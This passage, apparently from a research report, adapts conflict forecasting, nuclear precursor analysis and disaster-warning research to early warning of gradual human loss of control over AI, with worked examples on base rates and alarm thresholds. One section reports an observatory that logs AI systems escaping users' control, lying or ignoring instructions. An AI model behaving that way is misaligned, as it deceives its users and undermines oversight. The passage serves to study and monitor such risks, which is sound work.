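Mueller and Rauh also tested the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by how much of each a country exports. These predicted outbreaks far less well than conflict history did, even though they are updated monthly. Economists have studied commodity prices closely as a cause of conflict, because a change in the price of oil or coffee can alter both what people earn and what there is to fight over. But Mueller and Rauh remark that causes of conflict are typically not good predictors of it.

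A cause can be a poor predictor if its effect is small or it hardly varies. Mountains can shelter rebels, but as Goldstone and colleagues note, they do not change over time, so they do little to help predict when a stable country will become unstable. A good predictor may also be only a symptom. For example, less newspaper coverage of trade may help predict a war, but persuading newspapers to print more would not prevent it.

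Symptoms can show where to look, but preventing the event requires knowing its causes. At the insurer, a fall in the number of clerks who can process a claim unaided is probably a cause of irreversible delegation, and training more clerks should help. A fall in the time they spend on each file may only be a symptom. If managers responded by requiring at least two minutes per file, clerks could leave files open while they did something else. The indicator would then improve without the clerks getting any better at the job, and the warning would be lost. Anyone listing AI indicators should therefore note beside each one whether changing it is expected to change the outcome, and on what evidence.

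### Choosing without past cases

Goldstone and colleagues needed 117 known onsets to choose four indicators, and Mueller and Rauh trained their text model on more than 2,000 outbreaks. Nobody has observed a society-wide loss of human control over AI. A topic model could already sort company reports or trade publications by topic, but without known outcomes it could not identify which topics were warning signs. Experts can therefore choose indicators only by reasoning about how the loss of control would come about.

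Intelligence agencies have long experience of choosing indicators. After the surprise at Pearl Harbor and the start of the Cold War, American analysts developed "indications intelligence". They listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops and supplies, and then watched for those steps. Cynthia Grabo worked for an interagency warning centre and the committee it served. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) writes that analysts using the method correctly forecast both North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's intervention in the war. She also recalls a newcomer saying that the analysts could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

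The two successful Korean forecasts show that experts can choose useful indicators by reasoning, but a supporter of the method selected these examples. Judging how well the indicator lists worked would require a count of false alarms and missed attacks. The lists also relied on the enemy having a plan, since an army that intends to invade has to bring up fuel and ammunition. Gradual disempowerment needs no planner, so experts would have to reason about incentives and dependence instead.

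A related technique helps analysts avoid seeing only what they expect. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of the technique, explains that analysts write down competing explanations, list what they would expect to observe under each, and review the lists regularly. At the insurer, clerks might be opening fewer files because AI has freed them from routine claims to concentrate on difficult ones, or because they are losing the ability to judge claims. Under the first explanation, they should be spending longer on difficult claims and still catching the AI's errors, while under the second they should be missing more of those errors. Since a drop in the file-opening rate is consistent with both explanations, it should not trigger an alarm by itself.

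The most developed proposal for AI comes from Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. It has three steps:

1. Experts identify milestones on the way to the event. The organisers ask them about what they know first-hand, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods rather than guessing when AI will match humans.
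2. The experts draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each milestone to the others that it helps to bring about.
3. They choose as "canaries" the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that has to be passed before an important later milestone.

Cremer and Whittlestone give two examples. In the first, on election manipulation, campaign managers might report that voters stop replying once they realise they are chatting with a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and might choose sentiment analysis, the automatic recognition of opinions and feelings in text, as a canary. The second example draws on interviews with 25 experts about what was keeping AI from average human performance on economically relevant tasks. Based on the answers, Cremer and Whittlestone suggested three canaries, including a flexible memory that lets a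 system keep learning and revise what it knows.

Neither illustration tests the method. The first is hypothetical, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew the second graph themselves rather than with a group of experts. They acknowledge that the graphs will be uncertain, that new research may reveal missing arrows, and that only a trial can show how accurate the warnings are. The method also relies on a delay between a canary and the developments it warns of. Large language models learned to translate, summarise and hold a conversation within the same systems, which left little time between milestones. Both examples track AI capabilities, but loss of human control also depends on what people stop doing.

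The same steps can apply to people. Suppose the insurer's clerks, managers and software engineers map how the firm could become unable to handle claims without AI. Clerks who stop opening files get less practice, and managers see less reason to train new ones. With fewer trained clerks, the firm relies more on the AI, and the remaining clerks get even less practice. "Clerks stop opening files" has several outgoing arrows, so it is a possible canary. The departure of the last clerks able to train others is a bottleneck, because the firm can rebuild its skills fairly cheaply before they leave but has to look for teachers elsewhere afterwards. The map might be wrong, but it gives the insurer two specific things to record, and reasons for choosing them that others can dispute.

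Once enough organisations have failed a test of working without AI, researchers could use the Task Force's method to check these choices against outcomes. For each insurer that failed, they would pick three that had begun delegating at about the same time and still passed, and compare all four using records from two years before the failure. A dozen failures would support only rough conclusions, since some of Goldstone and colleagues' intervals were wide even with 117 onsets. The records would have to date from before anyone knew which insurers would fail, and insurers would need to keep the original figures alongside any later corrections. Researchers will not be able to test an indicator that nobody recorded in the early years, so it makes sense for the experts' first list to be longer than the one that eventually triggers alarms.

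## Base rates when the event is rare or has never happened

How seriously to take an alarm depends on the base rate of the event as well as the quality of the indicators. When an event is rare, most alarms can be false even if the model is good.

Goldstone and colleagues tested how well the Task Force's model would have worked for an analyst who had it in 1994. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they re-estimated the model using only earlier data and ranked the world's stable countries by risk, based on indicators from two years before. They counted a ranking in the top fifth as a warning.

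| | Onset of instability | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning (top fifth)** | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| **No warning** | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| **Total** | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model classified 1,010 of the 1,246 country-years correctly, or 81%, which fits the "over 80% accuracy" that Goldstone and colleagues report. But only 18 of its 251 warnings preceded a crisis, a precision of about 7%. Predicting stability for every country in every year would have been correct 98% of the time.

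In a typical year, the analyst would have had a list of about 25 countries, about two of which had a crisis. Still, a country on the list was more than four times as likely to have a crisis as the average country, and a country off it had a risk of only 0.3%. Narrowing the list to the top tenth of countries would have kept 14 of the 21 onsets and raised the precision to about 11%.

Some of the false alarms may also have been correct but early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. This is consistent with the 11%, since a constant risk of 11% a year adds up to about 45% over five years and 70% over ten. The list's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the length of the forecast. It is too weak to justify sending troops this year, but it may be a good guide to where a ten-year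 aid programme should go.

### Samples with too many crises

The model looked far better on the matched sample that Goldstone and colleagues used to build it, where 87% of the country-years in the top tenth had an onset two years later. It looked better because crises made up 25% of that sample, compared with 1.9% of all country-years.

The low precision in the 1995–2004 test could have been predicted from the matched sample. In that sample, the model flagged 80% of the onsets and 18% of the controls, giving 94 correct warnings and 64 false ones, or a precision of 59%. If the model flagged the same percentages in a population where 1.9% of country-years have an onset, its precision would be 8%, close to what the test found.

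An analyst who wants probabilities rather than a ranking has to correct for the sampling. The Task Force used logistic regression, which adds a constant to a contribution from each indicator to get the logarithm of the odds. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, set out a correction that changes only the constant:

corrected constant = estimated constant − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

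Here τ is the share of events in the real population and ȳ is their share in the sample. With τ at 1.9% and ȳ at 25%, the expression in square brackets is 51.6 × 0.333, or about 17.2, and its logarithm is about 2.85. Subtracting 2.85 from the constant divides every country's odds by 17.2. The indicators' odds ratios and the ranking of countries stay the same.

| Probability in the matched sample | Corrected probability |
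|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 87% | 28% |
| 95% | 52% |

Correcting the 87% figure gives 28%, which is higher than the 11% found in the real population. The two differ because the sample contains so many crises that a country needs a higher score to reach its top tenth than to reach the top tenth of all the world's countries.

Leaving out the correction can badly mislead a government. King (2005), in *State Failure*, cites two examples from an early version of the Task Force's work that he and Zeng had evaluated. The Task Force reported a 72% chance of state failure in Brazil and 45% in Somalia, but its model, correctly interpreted, implied 11% and 4%. Goldstone and colleagues applied the correction in their later study.

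The same problem arises when researchers compare insurers that failed a test of working without AI with a few that passed. The resulting probabilities will be far too high unless the researchers also know how common such failures are among all insurers. They could estimate that rate by testing a random sample of insurers, without collecting data on the indicators.

### One alarm, several meanings

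A single base rate for the whole world can also mislead, because risk differs so much between countries. Mueller and Rauh calculated how often violence resumes after it stops, counting any battle death as an outbreak. Immediately after fighting ends, the monthly chance of a new outbreak is close to 40%. It falls to 0.5% after two years and to about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks occur within two years of the last violence.

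Suppose that a warning system performs equally well everywhere, with a hit rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 3.6%, as in the invented example with 1,000 country-years. Its precision would still depend on where it was used:

| Time since the last violence | Monthly chance of an outbreak | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting has just stopped | about 40% | 93% |
| More than two years | 0.5% | about 10% |
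| More than ten years | about 0.2% | 4% |

In a country that has had ten years without conflict, where a warning would be most useful, 24 out of 25 alarms are false. Organisations may differ in a similar way, if those that have handed one kind of decision to AI find it easier to hand over the next. An analyst should therefore calculate separate base rates for organisations with and without an earlier delegation episode.

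Dividing data more finely lowers the share of observations that contain an event. In the data behind the VIEWS forecasts, 87% of country-months have no deaths from armed conflict. When researchers divide the map into cells about 55 km across, the share without deaths rises to 99%, according to Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries scored worse on common measures than a model that always predicted no change.

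Hegre and colleagues conclude that forecasters should publish a range of outcomes with a probability for each, rather than a single number. A place with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none has an expected toll of 1.2 deaths. A place where one person will probably die and two might can have the same expected toll, but only the first place is at risk of a catastrophe. Forecasts about human influence over AI would also need to give probabilities for the full range of outcomes, since the one that most worries people is at the far end.

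### When nothing has happened yet

Estimates become less reliable as the number of events falls, no matter how many cases without events the data include. King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. In a simplified case with one indicator, they find that the error in the model's constant term is roughly −0.5 divided by the number of events. The estimated odds are therefore about 5% too low with ten events and about 22% too low with two. The formula is undefined when there are no events, because it would require dividing by zero.

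Doctors often have to estimate the risk of death from a new operation before any patient has died. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If none of the first 100 patients has died, the risk of death is probably not zero and could be as high as about 3%.

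The rule comes from the chance of seeing no events in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the cases are independent and each has probability p of the event. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher p would make a record with no events less likely than that. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch and colleagues suggest using 3/n only for more than 30 cases.

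Suppose that 190 countries have used advanced AI for three years and none has lost control of it. That makes 570 country-years, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/570, or about 0.5% a year per country. Across 190 countries, that limit would still allow for about one loss of control every year.

The calculation also assumes that the 570 country-years are independent. That is roughly true of surgical patients, but not of countries that rely on the same few AI models. If a new model makes it cheap to replace civil servants in one country, it does so in the others at about the same time. In the extreme case, the event happens in all 190 countries in the same year or in none of them, so there are only three independent observations, one for each year. The exact formula then gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63% a year, which rules out almost nothing.

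The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Statisticians often adjust for clustered data by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. Nobody knows the real correlation here, but with 190 countries in each yearly cluster, a correlation of only 0.1 would make the 570 country-years worth about 29 independent ones and raise the upper limit to about 10% a year.

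The rule makes two other doubtful assumptions. The first is that the risk is constant, but AI systems keep improving and organisations keep giving them more to do. The second is that each year without a loss of control is a completed trial. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, so it is too early to count the past three years as safe.

Another approach is to combine the record with a prior, which is an estimate made before looking at it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for priors that draw on real knowledge of the subject. But with only three years of data, the result depends almost entirely on where the prior comes from. Suppose one analyst starts with a belief equivalent to one loss of control in 100 years, and another with one in 10. After three years without a loss of control, their estimates are one in 103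 and one in 13, which are still nearly eight times apart.

### Past transfers of power

Past regime changes are one possible source of a base rate. Of the Task Force's 141 episodes of instability, 44 consisted only of an adverse regime change, with no civil war or mass killing. Over about 7,500 country-years, that is a rate of 0.6% per country per year, or nearly 6% over a decade. Many of these regime changes were coups or other seizures of power in which citizens lost influence over the state, so they have something in common with disempowerment.

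The Task Force's figure depends heavily on which events count. It excludes regime changes that accompanied a war and, under the Task Force's rules, slow declines. V-Dem, which does record slow declines, lists 44 countries as currently in one, almost a quarter of the world's countries. This counts declines under way rather than new ones each year, but it suggests that gradual loss of political influence is much more common than the Task Force's figure implies.

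Past transfers of power are a limited guide to AI because power has always passed to other people. A general who seized the state still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and neighbouring countries could shelter his opponents. Past transfers show how often institutions fail to stop a shift of power within one country, but not how often AI would start one or how likely it is to happen in many countries at once. They are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk in a single country, but a poor one for estimating the risk worldwide.

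### Counting near misses

Engineers who run nuclear power stations also have to estimate the chance of a disaster with very few disasters to learn from. In 1978, a committee reviewing the main American study of reactor safety recommended analysing precursors, which are smaller events that could have led to an accident. After the accident at Three Mile Island the following year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to do so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure:

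1. Operators must report certain events to the regulator, such as a failed backup generator.
2. Reviewers compare each report with a list of criteria and discard about 85% of them.
3. Analysts enter the remaining events into a computer model of the power station, which contains the ways that its safety systems could fail. They ask how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong.
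4. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. Congress receives a report of every significant one.

For example, the South Texas nuclear plant lost its outside power supply in July 2024. The reactor shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. Analysts put the chance of core damage at four in a million, so the event counted as a precursor even though the safety systems worked.

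Adding up such probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect, even over a period with none. A hundred events, each with a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an accident, would add up to 0.01 expected accidents. Counting the events is much less informative because it ignores differences in their risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Both began with a loss of outside power.

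The nearest equivalent for AI is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It records cases in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied or ignored instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains that real-world cases matter because laboratory tests may provoke behaviour that would not occur in ordinary use. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the number of such cases in July 2026 at more than 300, nearly double the June figure.

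That increase is hard to interpret. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory relies on people's posts about incidents on the social network X, and that most of this year's posts came from software developers. The total would double if AI systems misbehaved twice as often, but also if twice as many developers used them or if developers became twice as likely to post about incidents. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must by law report incidents, and the regulator knows how many reactors there are and how long each has run.

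The third step of the nuclear procedure also can't be applied to the observatory's incidents, because nobody has a model for estimating the probability of permanent loss of control from an incident in which an AI system ignored an instruction. And these incidents involve AI systems doing what their users did not want, whereas in gradual disempowerment the systems may do exactly what people ask.

A precursor of gradual disempowerment could look like a service outage. Suppose an insurer's AI supplier fails for a day and the clerks can't process claims. Analysts could ask what else would have had to go wrong for the insurer to lose control of its claims permanently. If there was a 10% chance that no other supplier could take over and, in that case, a 20% chance that the firm could not retrain its staff, the probability of permanent loss is 2%. The insurer could test both figures. The 2% estimate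 would be too low if the replacement supplier used the same underlying model as the one that failed.

The method suits organisations best, because their working parts are visible. For a whole society, the list of safeguards would be largely guesswork. Still, recording outages and failed tests in a common format would take little effort, and the records would remain useful if researchers later built a better model.

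### Asking experts

The remaining substitute is to ask people who know the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid.

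These figures do not measure disempowerment. Mass death and the loss of all human influence over institutions could each happen without the other. Estimates of "p(doom)", the informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, have a similar problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

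An older survey of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, asked about disempowerment but combined it with extinction in a single question. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of one or the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the question's framing encourages such answers. The objection has some force, because respondents have no record of similar events to check their estimates against, and asking for the percentage chance of a catastrophe may itself suggest that the chance is not tiny.

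The most relevant question in the 2026 survey is about large economies becoming authoritarian. Two of the world's ten largest, China and Russia, already count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. As a rough historical comparison, the Task Force's rate of 0.6% a year implies about a 13% chance of two or more adverse regime changes among eight countries in 14 years, assuming their risks are independent. The eight are mostly rich, long-established democracies, so their historical risk should be lower. The experts therefore seem to expect rapid AI progress to raise the danger substantially, or to affect several countries at once. The forecast concerns power passing to authoritarian governments rather than to AI, but it can be checked in 2040.

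People who disagree about the base rate will also disagree about how high the risk is after an alarm. In the 1995–2004 test, a warning from the Task Force's model multiplied the odds of a crisis by about 4.5. If an alarm for loss of control over AI were equally good, someone who had put the risk at 0.1% a year would raise it to about 0.4%, and someone who had put it at 10% would raise it to 33%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they would probably still disagree about whether to act.

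Testing organisations could narrow that disagreement. If 600 insurers each worked without AI for a week and 12 failed, the base rate would be 2%, whatever anyone had believed beforehand. If none failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.5%, provided the insurers did not all depend on the same supplier.

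## Setting the alarm threshold

People who agree about the risk may still disagree about whether to act, because they weigh a missed crisis and a false alarm differently. Whoever sets the alarm threshold settles that disagreement in advance, whether or not they consider how harmful each error would be.

Goldstone and colleagues did not estimate how harmful a missed crisis or a false alarm would be. To avoid an arbitrary threshold, they made the two error rates roughly equal, missing about 20% of crises and flagging 18% of stable controls. That was a reasonable way to compare models, but a government that adopted the same rule would be implicitly judging the relative harm of the two errors.

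Crises begin in about 19 of every 1,000 country-years, so these equal error rates would produce about four missed crises and 179 false alarms. Suppose that, near this threshold, catching another 1% of the crises means flagging another 1% of the peaceful country-years. Per 1,000 country-years, that adds 0.19 caught crises and 9.8 false alarms, or about 52 false alarms for each extra crisis caught. A government that stops lowering the threshold there is acting as if catching one crisis were worth 52 false alarms. If crises began in only 2 of every 1,000 country-years, a government following the same rule would be acting as if catching one were worth about 500 false alarms, even though each crisis would be no worse.

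### Putting a price on each outcome

Mueller and Rauh start from the costs instead. In their model, a government pays I for an intervention, which has a probability p of preventing a conflict that would otherwise break out. A conflict causes damage VD, and peace has a cost VP, which they later set at zero. This gives four possible costs:

| | Conflict would break out | Peace would last |
|---|---|---|
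| **Intervene** | I + pVP + (1 − p)VD | I + VP |
| **Do nothing** | VD | VP |

If peace would have lasted anyway, intervening wastes I. If conflict would have broken out, intervening still costs I but saves VD − VP with probability p. For a country with an estimated risk r, the expected saving is therefore r × p(VD − VP), and intervening is worthwhile if this is more than I. Rearranging gives the break-even risk:

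r > I / (p(VD − VP))

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, intervening is not worthwhile even when conflict is certain.

Mueller and Rauh assumed that a month of intervention costs $1 billion and that an outbreak causes $100 billion of damage. For comparison, they cite a World Bank estimate that Syria's civil war cost $226 billion in lost output by the end of 2016. If one intervention in four works, intervention breaks even when the risk of an outbreak is 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%. If only one in twenty works, the break-even risk is 20%. A government with weaker tools should therefore intervene only where the risk is greatest.

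They found their own thresholds by calculating the total cost of using each possible cut-off with their forecasts for 2005 to 2020. The cut-offs with the lowest cost were 4.7% for the more effective interventions and about 20% for the less effective ones. These are close to the values the formula gives, which suggests that the model's probabilities were roughly right around those levels.

With the 4.7% threshold, an outbreak followed about 16% of warnings. That share is well above 4.7% because many flagged countries were far over the threshold. Five out of six interventions would have gone to countries where no fighting was about to start, but under these assumptions the policy would still have saved $13 trillion. It would have required about 25 interventions a month, costing about $300 billion a year.

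The $100 billion figure is hard to defend as an average. A single death can count as an outbreak in Mueller and Rauh's data. At $100 billion each, the 2,112 outbreaks would total $211 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. If the average outbreak caused $10 billion of damage, the break-even risk for the more effective interventions would rise from 4% to 40%, and the less effective ones would never be worthwhile. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that good estimates of the cost and effectiveness of prevention are hard to find.

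### What prevention might return

The model also treats each month as a separate decision, although a government that waits can intervene later, and a war that starts now makes future wars more likely. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, includes both effects in a simulation. It sorts countries into 12 stages of risk and estimates how often they move between stages. A country at very low risk nearly always stays there for another quarter, while one in heavy violence has to pass through months or years of high risk before it is safe again. In the simulation, an intervention makes a move towards peace slightly more likely and a move towards war slightly less likely.

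They estimate that each dollar spent on prevention saves $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in high-risk countries that have had some. An earlier World Bank estimate was $16. The new figures are averages for the poorer three-quarters of countries and depend on several assumptions:

- Interventions are 5% effective and start within a quarter of the forecast.
- They cost $3 per person per year, plus $40,000 for each death expected at the country's stage of risk.
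- A life is worth $900,000, and the discount rate for future gains and losses is 4%.

Nobody has observed returns like these. A large part comes from avoided losses in economic output. If the simulation leaves out lost output and assumes that interventions are only 2% effective and that acting late is very expensive, prevention pays for itself at just four of the 12 stages. When the simulation includes lost output, prevention always appears worthwhile. A government with a limited budget could still use the results to rank countries, but not to set a level of risk below which it should do nothing.

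### Whether false alarms dull the response

Both models treat the cost of a false alarm as the money wasted on the intervention. There may be a further cost if people who took precautions for nothing ignore the next warning. Much of the evidence comes from tornadoes in the United States, where about three in four warnings are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*

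*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that were false, from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter inferred it from casualties without observing whether people took shelter.

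Surveys that asked people how they responded to warnings disagree about whether false alarms discourage protective action. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. How common people thought false alarms were did not predict what they did. Nearly 65% rated the frequency at only one or two out of ten, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Lim and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no link between the actual ratio and protective action. But in the average participant's county about 87% of warnings were false, so their results are weak evidence about places where false alarms are rare. PreventionWeb summarises a flood study in which people who believed false alarms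 were common were less likely to evacuate, whatever the actual ratio.

People may also fail to respond for reasons unrelated to trust. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in Georgia. Most had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go.

In the largest study of how people actually respond to warnings, *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly after the early alerts but responded much less to those in the summer of 2022. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the most time under alert, and neither false alarms nor a switch to sheltering at home explained the decline. Van Dijcke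 and colleagues estimate that a sustained response could have prevented 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months. If they are right, people can tire of even correct warnings, so a warning system should limit the number and length of its alarms as well as the share that are false.

These studies make some loss of response plausible, but its size is very uncertain. A government could include it in the formula by adding a cost F for each false alarm, making the break-even risk (I + F) / (p(VD − VP) + F). In Mueller and Rauh's example with the more effective interventions, setting F at $1 billion would raise the threshold from 4% to 7.7%. The right value of F depends on the audience. A small group of officials who receive regular briefings may tolerate more false alarms than the public, especially if they know how many to expect.

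The wording of a warning may matter too. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, people were more likely to trust and follow winter-weather warnings that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Lim and colleagues note that reducing the share of false alarms did not significantly affect compliance in the same study. People who are told that a risk is 10% also know to expect that nothing will happen nine times out of ten.

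The people who issue warnings also have their own reasons to set the threshold too high. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely, large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand could partly protect analysts from that blame, since they could point to the rule.

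### Applying the formula to AI

The same formula can help an organisation decide how to respond when it delegates more decisions to AI. Suppose an insurer would lose $20 million if it could no longer process claims without its AI system. Training more clerks would cost $400,000 and have a 40% chance of preventing this. The break-even risk is $400,000/(0.4 × $20 million), or 5%.

The threshold depends on whose losses count. If $15 million of the damage would fall on customers and former employees, an insurer that counted only its own $5 million would wait until the risk reached 20%. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would want a lower threshold.

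When people restrict a useful AI system, they lose its benefits, and that loss belongs in I. Suppose a welfare agency's system settles claims in two days, while its staff would take thirty. Suspending the system would make every claimant wait four weeks longer, whether or not the alarm was correct. In the Task Force's test on 1995–2004 data, there were about 13 false alarms for every correct one. If the agency's alarms were equally imprecise and it suspended the system after each one, about 13 of every 14 suspensions would delay claims for no good reason. If a medical system saves lives, the lives lost by suspending it also belong in I, at the same value as any lives counted in VD.

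These benefits are a serious argument against low thresholds. They are also easier to measure than the harm from delegation, since the agency can count delayed claims next month but may not know for years whether its staff have lost the ability to decide them. An analyst who counts only what is easy to measure will therefore set the threshold too high, while one who ignores the forgone benefits because they seem minor beside the loss of human control will set it too low.

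### When the loss is permanent

The formula is hard to apply when VD is the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation, because people could value that loss so differently. Suppose someone values it at $1,000 trillion, several years of world output, and considers a $1 billion response with a 5% chance of preventing it. The break-even risk is one in 50,000. Someone who also counts the interests of all future generations could multiply the value by a thousand or a million, and the threshold would fall in proportion, reaching zero if they treated the loss as infinitely bad.

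No feasible record could show that the yearly risk is below one in 50,000. By the rule of three, that would take 150,000 country-years without a loss of control, or nearly 800 years of observing 190 countries, even if their risks were independent. Every reading of every indicator would therefore justify an alarm, and people could not tell from a constant alarm when the danger had increased. The formula would also justify almost any expense. At an estimated risk of 1%, it would justify spending up to $500 billion on a response with a 5% chance of success.

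One reply is that drastic responses can also cause permanent harm. A government with the power to shut down any AI system might use it to disable its opponents' systems and keep itself in office. Let q be the chance that a response causes a loss as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. When q is small, the response reduces the overall chance of such a loss by about rp − q, so it is worthwhile if:

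r > q/p + I/(p × VD)

As VD grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change. If a response has a 5% chance of working and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent loss, the threshold cannot fall below 2%, however much is at stake. An enormous potential loss therefore can't justify a drastic response by itself. However, nobody can estimate q well, so a government could not simply adopt a threshold calculated this way.

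The reply does not help with safe, inexpensive measures, for which q is practically zero. For those, a very low threshold may be correct. A measure whose break-even risk is below the base rate is worth taking everywhere, without waiting for an alarm. Keeping written instructions for handling claims by hand is probably one such measure. Alarms are useful only for measures that are too expensive or risky to take all the time.

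### Separate thresholds for separate steps

When one alarm triggers one large response, people have to choose between overreacting and doing nothing. The alternative is a series of responses, each with its own threshold. The table shows three options for the insurer, using invented figures and potential damage of $20 million. Each option replaces the one above it.

| Response | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss | Worth more than doing nothing above | Worth more than the previous option above |
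|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks practise without AI one day a month | $50,000 | 10% | 2.5% | – |
| Train more clerks | $400,000 | 40% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Suspend the AI system for six months | $3 million | 60% | 25% | 65% |

The last column is the right one for choosing between responses. Suspending the system beats doing nothing once the risk passes 25%, but it costs $2.6 million more than training clerks and is only 20 percentage points more likely to work. The extra money is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.6/(0.2 × 20), or 65%. An insurer that compared suspension only with doing nothing would suspend its system at risks between 25% and 65%, when training clerks would be better.

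When the estimated risk is below 2.5%, none of these responses is worth its cost, but an audit might be. Suppose the estimated risk is 2%, and an outside auditor charges $50,000 to test the clerks with planted errors. Suppose also that the audit flags every insurer heading for the loss, but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The insurer would train more clerks only if the audit flagged it.

In the 2% of cases where the danger is real, training costs $400,000 and saves an expected $8 million, a net gain of $7.6 million. Averaged over all cases, that gain is $152,000. The audit costs $50,000, and unnecessary training after false alarms costs another $39,000 on average, which leaves the insurer with an average gain of $63,000. Training clerks without an audit would have lost money. With these figures, the audit is worthwhile at any risk above about 1.2%.

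The same reasoning suggests that a first-level alarm about AI should trigger an audit, with restrictions only if the audit finds a problem. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary audit but leave a useful system running. This only works if the audit can tell a dangerous delegation from a harmless one and finishes while there is still time to act. An audit that misses half the dangerous cases could be worse than none if managers treat a pass as proof of safety.

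Time also affects the choice because some options disappear. The formula compares acting now with never acting, but an insurer that can train clerks next year for the same price may do better to wait for more evidence. If its last two experienced trainers are about to retire, however, and the same training would cost $2 million without them, waiting would raise the break-even risk from 5% to 25%. The insurer would then need much stronger evidence before acting, while its clerks were losing their skills.

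Paying the trainers to stay keeps the cheaper response available. It can also reduce VD, because an organisation that can rebuild its skills faces a costly interruption instead of a permanent loss. For society as a whole, this may be the most practical way to handle the problem of unlimited losses, because people can estimate the cost of keeping the ability to regain control even though they cannot agree on a price for losing it forever.

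Keeping the option of returning to human control costs money every year, even when nobody uses it. A competitor that lets its trainers go can charge lower premiums, so an insurer may be unable to keep its own unless a regulator requires every insurer to keep theirs.

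## How accurate the forecasts have been, and why accuracy decays

An alarm threshold is useful only while the forecast probabilities are roughly right. Mueller and Rauh could check their probabilities against 15 years of outcomes, but a model that forecasts well in one decade can do badly in the next.

### The Task Force model's second decade

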